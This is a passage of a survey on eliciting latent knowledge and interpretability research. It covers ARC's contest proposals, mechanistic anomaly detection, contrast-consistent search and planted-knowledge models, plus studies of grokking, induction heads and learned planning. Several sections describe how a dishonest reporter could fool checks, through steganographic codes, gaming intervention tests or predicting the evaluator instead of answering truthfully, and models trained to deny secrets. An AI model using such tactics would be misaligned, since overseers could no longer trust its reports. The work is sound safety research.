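Other entrants proposed giving many reporters random subsets of the activations, hoping that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. This works badly if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose that translation needs a million particular activations and simulation needs ten others. If developers drop activations independently, at a rate that leaves the whole million intact half of the time, they will remove at least one of the ten only about 7 times in a million, so almost every reporter that could translate could also simulate.

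Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an anonymous entrant, proposed compressing the predictor's state before giving it to the reporter. Another model would summarize the state in enough detail to answer many questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. A reporter given only the summary would have difficulty predicting what a person watching the video would think.

The counterexample is a compressor that does the human simulation itself, working out what a person would believe and storing only that. The summary would be very short because it would leave out everything the predictor knows that means nothing to people, but it would also contain all of the person's mistakes. ARC was not sure that any model could do this efficiently, since the simplest method requires going through every possible world. It expected a real compressor to translate in some places and imitate people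 in others.

### Testing how the answers change

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. A robber might hide a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the second, and so on. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing wrong. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only slightly.

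Applying the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's activations. But if the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the activations while greatly changing the world they describe. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change suddenly, and the human simulator's might change more smoothly. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

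Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to intervene on the predictor. A person chooses a counterfactual answer to a question, for example that the robber dropped the diamond. Developers find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give this answer, rerun the rest of the prediction, and ask the reporter more questions. People then judge whether the new answers make sense together. If the reporter is honest, they should, because the change would have altered the predictor's own representation of the robber.

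A dishonest reporter could pass the test by using one small part of the predictor as a signal. It would simulate a person in the usual way unless that part had been altered, in which case it would decode the alteration as an assumption and simulate a person who makes that assumption. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's representation of the robbery, so the search for the smallest change would find the signal, and the resulting answers would all be plausible.

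Other winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Direct translation may be the easiest solution for a simple predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. Many machine learning researchers have a similar hope for honesty in general. The strategy fails if the predictor acquires a second way of predicting the world, as when a predictor that tracked cells in the Game of Life starts to track moving objects too. An honest reporter then needs a whole new translator for the second method, even while the predictor hardly uses it, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler.

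### Making the reporter useful to a second AI

The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second model with some task, usually guessing the predictor's activations. A human simulator's answers contain only what a person would conclude from the video, so they should help less than honest answers.

The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words, which is called steganography. ARC thought this was essentially always possible, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that steganography defeated. Better proposals limited the reporter to a few possible answers, or checked the answers for consistency. For these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts that people cannot check and that have little bearing on anything else, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

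The reporter could use the same code when answering the most important question, whether tampering has happened. If tampering happens in 1% of cases, an honest yes or no carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, because the answer is nearly always no. If people can't tell whether the answer is true, the reporter can use it to send a full bit about something else, so rewarding information would favour a false answer about tampering.

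### Choosing a reporter by its explanation

The proposals try to recognise the honest reporter by what it reads or how its answers behave. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about an approach in an appendix to their report, which was to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11, and both reporters give answers that fit this expectation. The translator's answers fit because the predictor represents the two facts and a connection between them, which in a simple case could be a large weight between two neurons. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent.

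Training could therefore select a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer simple reasons. It could also prefer reasons that depend on facts about the predictor over reasons that depend on the reporter's own workings. A more principled version would treat a reason $r$ as evidence for the hypothesis $H$ that the reporter correctly matches the human and machine descriptions of the same world:

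$$\frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \text{a random reporter})}$$

If only one reporter in a million were honest, this ratio would have to exceed about a million before honesty became the more likely explanation. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a reason is.

Tao Lin's item on Nanda's list is a similar proposal to use the length of the shortest explanation of the model's behaviour as a training loss. A commenter on the list asked why this was not just a preference for simple models. The question matters because the human simulator can be the simpler reporter, so such a preference could favour it.

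The reply was that a short program can need a long explanation. The axioms of arithmetic take up a few lines, but an explanation of how often prime numbers occur has to include the axioms and much more. A short program can compute a cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of the first 2,000 primes, but the only explanation of the result may be a record of the whole computation. Another reader suggested that the loss would then favour fast programs. But a slow program can also have a short explanation, since a proof that a loop works doesn't get longer when the loop repeats a million times instead of ten.

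These replies show that explanation length is a different measure, but the loss also has to favour honesty. It was supposed to do so because the honest reporter looks up the predictor's concept and reports it, while other reporters look up the same concept and then do something more, which lengthens the explanation. A commenter pointed out that a human simulator may never look up the concept. Its explanation could then be shorter than the honest reporter's, and the loss would favour the simulator.

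### Heuristic arguments and mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC next tried to define an explanation mathematically. A heuristic argument, like a proof, derives a conclusion from the structure of a system, but it may assume that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. With no known connection between them, a heuristic argument puts the probability of an alarm at $10^{-18}$. If somebody notices that the first condition tends to cause the second, the estimate goes up.

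Daniel Filan, introducing Mark Xu of ARC on AXRP in 2023, described heuristic arguments as a way to formalize what a mechanism is. ARC wanted to use them for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. In the vault example, the camera usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers would find an argument that explains this regularity on trusted data, then check whether it also explains the predicted video for each new plan. If the video shows a diamond because of a screen in front of the camera, the argument does not explain it, and the developers would reject the plan.

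This avoids the hardest part of ELK, since nobody has to find the predictor's concept of a diamond or get a reporter to express it. But the video could also look normal for a new and harmless reason, such as a new kind of lock protecting the diamond. Filan and Xu discussed the difficulty of relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour.

The explanations were also now meant for algorithms rather than people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human reader. ARC wants these explanations to be complete, whereas nearly all other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can use.

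By 2026 mechanistic anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner", according to a personal account by a researcher at ARC. If it worked, it would deal with both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. But nobody had turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher could not say even roughly how it would work. The researcher listed the method as an optional part of ARC's plan.

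ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the claim that this is always possible. The estimates must not assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour, so passing every test would not count as evidence of how a model behaves in other situations. Suppose that an initial argument gives a network an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. The kind of estimator ARC wants would count only those 100 inputs, giving $100/2^n$ if there are $2^n$ possible inputs, until it had an explanation that covered the others.

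There is now a working example. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the known distribution of a network's inputs and calculate an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. They describe each distribution by its averages, its covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far it departs from a normal distribution. For a network of width $n$ and an error of about $\varepsilon$, the computing time grows as

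$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for sampling, provided that the depth is fixed and the permitted error is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing power, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which are the ones that matter for catastrophes.

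These networks were untrained, with random weights. Trained networks have structure, which somebody would have to find and pass on to the estimator. According to the 2026 account, ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure to find good small examples would be a "huge red flag".

ARC also has to deal with scrambled networks, an obstacle that defeated one family of contest entries. Those entrants wanted to detect a human simulator by checking whether another model could use the simulator's activations to predict people. ARC replied that the simulator could be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that reading the code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analyzing the finished network would not help. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record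 each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this would take about as much computing power as the training itself.

### Looking for truth without labels

In December 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method intended to extract knowledge from existing language models, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It needs no labelled answers, so human mistakes in labels can't affect its results.

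For each question, the researchers make a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the model's activations for both, then adjust the activations so that a probe cannot simply detect which text ends in "Yes". Finally, they fit a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the first and $p^-$ for the second, by minimizing the average of

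$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, but the second term would then be 0.25. A probe that gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other has a loss of zero.

The loss does not depend on which text gets the 1, so a probe that reverses every answer does equally well, and the researchers have to decide separately which direction means "true". The more serious problem for ELK is that people's beliefs have the same structure as the truth. Somebody who believes that the diamond is in the vault also denies that it is missing, so a probe that tracked what people believe would also have a loss of zero, and nothing in the method favors the truth.

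*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also suggested that the consistency loss might not be very important. In its comparison with standard unsupervised methods, much of the result seemed to come from those methods and the paired texts.

### Models with planted knowledge

To test a method, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers while representing the right ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Their "quirky" models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the text and make systematic errors when the name is Bob. The main test copies the vault problem, in which people can label only the easy cases. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's, counting only questions where the correct answer differs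 from Bob's. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe matches the correct answers, and 0 means it matches Bob's errors.

The probes recovered the truth on the hard questions to a significant extent, and training them on easy questions alone made them only slightly worse. This is encouraging for the simple strategy of training on easy cases and hoping that honesty carries over to hard ones. But the training that taught the models Bob's errors also taught them to give the true answers for Alice, so they had a usable representation of the truth in human terms. ARC's counterexamples concern models that might not have such a representation.

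*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used similar models to test a practical version of ARC's idea. The detectors learned what a model's internal activity looked like in a trusted setting and flagged cases that differed substantially. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues thought the technique might be good enough where little was at stake.

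Researchers have since tried other ways to decide whether two outputs come from the same mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which measure how much the model's results on two examples depend on the same parameters. A defender who receives a model of unknown origin compares each new input with a set of trusted examples. An output that depends on different parameters may come from a mechanism that the trusted examples never used. Researchers can measure this dependence without the formal theory of explanations that ARC had hoped for.

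Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that use a fact but deny knowing it. They trained three kinds:

| Model | What it knows | Main training data | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word, which it hints at but never says | 300 conversations | The word, in one guess |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in its prompt, which it follows but won't reveal | 43,000 examples | The instruction, in five guesses |
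| User gender | The user's gender, which affects its advice | 500 examples | The gender, in one guess |

The small datasets for the first and third models could have left unnatural traces in the activations and made interpretability look better than it is. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples. They also confirmed that the models could use their secrets in new tasks about as well as the original models when told the secret outright.

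A smaller language model then acted as the auditor, using evidence from one elicitation method at a time. The best methods did not use the models' internals. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. The interpretability methods also consistently helped the auditor, but not as much. One was the logit lens, which shows the words a model ranks as likely at an intermediate layer. In selected examples, words connected with women ranked highly while the model denied that it knew the user's gender.

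All of these secrets are easy for people to understand and check, which made the experiments possible but leaves out the hardest part of ELK.

### Progress since the report

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. After about nine months of work, ARC's researchers had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found a fundamental obstacle. They later stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the report. They did not find a solution, and the clearest result on why the problem is hard came in 2026.

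*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model. The paper calls an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable. If an evaluator judges every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other situation, an honest model and a model that predicts the evaluator's verdicts get the same rewards in training, so such training may produce either. If the evaluator also makes predictable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all situations predicts the evaluator's verdicts rather than answering honestly.

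This is a precise version of the argument about the two reporters. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the impossibility holds even without the mismatch of concepts that ARC thought was central to the problem. But the theorem rules out only certainty, and does not establish how often training would go wrong in practice. It also does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

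Work on behavioural methods continues in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), in which developers train a language model under several standards of oversight and tell it which one applies. They hope that, once in use, the model will draw on its own knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want. Some contest entrants in 2022 similarly proposed training a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, numbered in order, and then asking it for the judgment of a much higher-numbered one. ARC objected that the model might simply learn how the data for each number was produced, and could then behave badly when given a number that no real evaluator had.

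## Using interpretability to test theories about alignment

Deceptive alignment and the human simulator began as arguments about models that nobody had built yet. Researchers could debate them from first principles, but observing existing models' behaviour rarely settled the debate, because rival theories often predict the same behaviour in training. Four entries in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* propose looking for evidence inside existing models.

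If researchers could find out why a model gave a misaligned answer, each experiment would produce much richer data. The other three entries are about finding real examples of failures so far described only in theory, principles that still hold as models grow, and early signs of a sudden change in ability or alignment.

Testing theories this way doesn't require a tool that can certify a model as safe. Hubinger thought that understanding individual parts of a model would do little to solve alignment directly but could still speed up the field a lot. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger warned that without feedback on how training changes a model's internal structure, developers have to get that structure right on the first try, even though some problems are very hard to predict. With that feedback, researchers can learn why a theory is wrong about a small model and correct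 it before a mistake becomes dangerous.

### One goal or many

A commenter on Nanda's list came to favour one argument over the others, that interpretability would help predict future systems, and suggested using interpretability to decide between two theories of how AI systems acquire values. One is that training gives a network a single objective that it pursues everywhere, and the other is that training gives it many narrower objectives and the situation determines which is active. The commenter also wanted to know how rewards produce these objectives, for example what changes inside an agent when developers reward it for writing a particular line of code.

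The answer affects how much researchers can learn from a safety test. If a model has one general objective, researchers who identify it can predict what the model will do in new situations. But if that objective is misaligned, the model has a reason to behave well in every test until it can act freely. If a model instead has many objectives, each triggered by certain situations, good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, though there may be no single hidden goal behind everything the model does.

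To test theories like these, researchers first work out what each one implies about the network's internals. If the network has a single general objective, one representation of the goal should drive its behaviour everywhere. If it has triggered objectives, there should be several representations, and something in the input should determine which one drives behaviour. Researchers then look for these representations, for instance with probes. Because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output, they also alter any representation they find and check whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts, and whether a random alteration of the same size has a smaller effect.

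### A sudden change with a known cause

Nanda's example of a sudden change came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022), which Anthropic had published three days before the list. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training to see when they learned to use earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. They measured it by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). It then rose to about 0.4, so the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

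The rise happened in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, formed in the same window. The models' predictions changed as one would expect. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

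Olsson and colleagues also altered the models to test whether induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning or merely coincided with it. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer to pass on information about the previous token. One-layer models therefore can't form induction heads, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine information from neighbouring tokens, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

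Some safety researchers worried that in-context learning might be mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network runs an optimisation process of its own. Olsson and colleagues found that small models mostly used induction heads for in-context learning, and saw no sign of mesa-optimisers. This weakened the theory somewhat, but only for small models. They ran no removal experiments on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and had only 15 snapshots of those models' training.

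*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a later experiment on a simpler task, also found that loss dropped suddenly as induction circuits formed. After the drop, cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output lowered the network's accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, although these heads had helped earlier in training. The network had apparently replaced a cruder method with the induction circuit.

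Later work has given less support to the broader claim that induction heads are behind most in-context learning in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task, in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The study gave each model ten worked examples of a task and then a new question, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

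Heads with high induction scores tend to have fairly high function-vector scores, and vice versa, so the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this damaged in-context learning about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads did much more damage. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, and on their measure induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

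Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, while the reverse never happens. Induction heads may therefore help a model learn the function-vector mechanism that later replaces them.

### A sudden change with gradual causes

In August 2022, Nanda posted an analysis of another abrupt change, called grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later suddenly starts to generalise. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave a full account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but did badly on the others until about 10,000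 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. It places each number on a circle by computing $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and the same for $b$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. It then adds the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, with the standard identities:

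$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over the values of $k$ that it uses. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 only if $c$ is the right answer.

The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on some circles is far from it on others.

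Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its performance significantly worse. Keeping only those five lowered its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it was already present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. One measure was how well the network did on its training data with the five frequencies removed. If it had only memorised the answers, removing the frequencies would hardly affect its performance.

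| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Performance on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and does not yet use the five frequencies | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | It comes to rely more and more on the trigonometric algorithm | Still poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | It sheds the memorised answers | Rises suddenly |

Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation, so the penalty pushed the network towards the algorithm and then removed the memorised answers. The sudden gain came during this clean-up, after the algorithm had formed.

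This supports the idea that an abrupt change in behaviour can have a gradual internal cause, which developers might monitor. It gives much weaker support to the idea that they could forecast such changes. The researchers had to know the five final frequencies before they could compute their measures, so someone watching a new network train would not have known what to track. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the change would happen. In the induction-head case, the heads themselves formed abruptly, so a gradual warning may not always exist.

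### Goals in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) came close to the test the commenter had proposed. It studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right, so the training results fitted the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of going to the top-right corner equally well. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it, heading for the corner instead.

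The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They tried to predict its choice from the distance between the corner and the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps along the path from the decision point to the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the decision point still helped predict the choice after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

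Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context. The predictions alone don't establish this, because a network with one fixed objective that traded off cheese against distance would also make predictable choices. The network's activations provided stronger evidence. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

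They could also redirect the network by setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that point to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. The network sometimes did not respond to this false signal, just as it sometimes did not respond to real cheese. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of their edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that they had not found.

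The network had a distinct representation of one goal, which influenced its behaviour only in some situations. This is evidence for the theory of triggered objectives over the theory of one general objective. But the network was small and could not reason about its own goals, and some theories expect a more capable system to arrive at a single objective through such reasoning.

Language models with planted motives give mixed evidence on whether a model has a common objective or objectives triggered by context. In the rebuilt auditing game, a single feature linked several unrelated biases, which fits a common objective. The model that promoted a fictional chip company may have believed it had this goal only when talking to business customers, which fits triggered objectives. Researchers designed both motives and the training that produced them, so we can't tell from these cases which arrangement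 ordinary training tends to produce.

### Planning in games

Mesa-optimisation also implies that a network trained only to earn reward could learn to search through possible actions and choose between them, rather than learn a large collection of rules of thumb. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, is a good test of this because boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

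Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that played a box-pushing game without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning procedure. For each square of the board, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own movements. The probes predicted far better from the agent's activations than from the board itself. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the routes improved, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that was blocked.

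They then built levels with a short route and a long route, and altered the agent's activations so that its plan followed the long route. They counted an alteration as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made alterations of similar size using random probes.

| Alteration | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
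| Agent's own path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar agent plans. They found 59 channels that stored planned moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the planning channels still cut it by 41.3%, so most of the gap is not due to there being more of them.

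The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers used this knowledge to get it to solve a 40 × 40 level, by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large.

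These results are good evidence that ordinary training for reward can produce an internal search, as the theory of mesa-optimisation predicted. They don't support the more alarming part of the theory, in which the search serves a goal the developers did not intend. This agent searched for ways to push boxes onto targets, as its developers intended.

The results from chess are more complicated. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off its external search and examined only the network that suggests moves. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't, because these were less likely to be solvable by rules of thumb.

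A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, counting the opponent's reply as a turn. Corrupting the activations on the square where the piece would land in that later move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Corrupting the most important of the unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55, so the network was using information about a future move to choose its present one.

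Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then looked at puzzles the same network got wrong. At each layer, they read off the move it would have chosen. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was still working. In 97% of these cases, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

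Most of the right moves were sacrifices, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is what Nanda meant by richer data. A tester who saw only the wrong move might have tried to improve the network's calculation, when the problem was its preference for safe play.

Many alignment arguments assume that if a network contains a planner, its behaviour will follow the plan. The Leela result also weakens this assumption, because a learned preference could overrule a correct calculation. A language model might similarly contain a search for some goal without that search controlling what it does, or have abilities that tests don't reveal.

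### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but may already represent words it will write later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and studied how it plans when it writes poems. Later work has tried to establish what would count as planning.

Being able to predict a future word from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. The paper therefore requires that a representation of the planned word cause the model both to write that word later and to write a context that leads up to it. A representation of "apple" would meet both conditions if it caused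 the model to write "an" and then "apple". The paper links planning ability to scale.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test. Researchers find a sparse-autoencoder feature that promotes a future word, subtract it from the activations and regenerate the passage. If the model had been planning, it should no longer write that word, and some of the words leading up to it should change too.

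Models do not always plan this way. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), earlier studies found information that could support planning in only some models. The paper examines where this information is and whether it moves as the model computes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. The model's predictions drew most on recent computation, but it also kept unused information about correct continuations.

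That dependence on the task is a problem for precursor checking, Hubinger's idea of ruling out deception by showing that a model plans only a short way ahead. Even if it does so on the tasks researchers tested, it might plan further ahead on others. But choosing a word a line in advance is very different from behaving well throughout training to achieve a goal afterwards, and these experiments did not find that kind of long-term planning.

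### From small models to general theories

Most of the clearest results come from small networks and may not hold in larger ones. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took much manual work and that their progress measures applied only to small networks doing one task. In research on induction heads, the mechanism that mattered in a model with 70 million parameters mattered much less in one with 7 billion. The same behaviour can also have different causes. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 forms induction heads by a second method, which relies on the positions of tokens.

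Some findings do carry over. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to add numbers shown as pictures. It was a different kind of model from the small transformer and took a different kind of input, but it also grokked and combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. The algorithm is therefore less likely to be a quirk of that one transformer. But the task was still modular addition, so the result is little evidence of whether methods that work on arithmetic will work on goals.

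A researcher can also find a convincing explanation that is wrong. In earlier studies of induction heads, researchers removed some heads that also acted as function-vector heads, and attributed the whole effect to induction. Hubinger expected mistakes like this at a larger scale, and warned that people who don't know what it looks like to really understand one part of a model could easily fool themselves about its overall properties.

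Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a network is uninterpretable when their tool just doesn't suit it. When researchers applied Nanda's method to networks that multiply numbers, they found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to their Fourier transform, which was the kind that suits addition. A transform suited to multiplication showed that the networks reduce multiplication to addition.

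It does this with discrete logarithms, which can be illustrated with remainders after division by 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, the network could multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents:

$$2 \times 6 = 3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5 = 5 \pmod 7$$

The researchers had been looking for the right kind of structure, but they were using the wrong coordinates. Nobody knows in advance which coordinates are right for a language model.

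A mathematical theory of deep learning might avoid some of these problems by predicting what training will produce, so nobody would have to reverse engineer each network. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a debate between Segerie and Bushnaq, one argument for a deeper science of networks is that growing models could show "weird thermodynamics" that behavioural tests would not predict. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares working without such theories to structural engineering without models of wind shear. It also urges researchers to work on problems that matter instead of only toy ones.

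Olsson and colleagues made a similar comparison to physics. Scaling laws relate a few large-scale quantities, as thermodynamics does, while interpretability studies a network's individual parts, which are like the particles. Statistical physics connected the two levels, and they hoped the sudden formation of induction heads, which is visible both in the loss curve and in individual heads, could help connect them in neural networks.

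Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) developed part of such a theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. For a simplified transformer and a minimal task, they proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time. Nanda and colleagues could not make this kind of prediction about when grokking would happen. But the theory explains a simple structure that the researchers had found in the weights, so it still depended on inspecting them.

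## Changing how AI is built, used and governed

Understanding how networks work could also affect decisions beyond any one model. Olah and others hoped it would influence whether companies build AI agents at all, how engineers design models, and what rivals and governments are willing to accept. This would require both good tools and people making different choices once they had them.

### Learning from a model without deploying it

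In 2019, most people working on AI safety assumed that developers would build agents, meaning AI systems that act in the world. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes microscope AI as an alternative, in which people study what a model has learned and act on that knowledge themselves.

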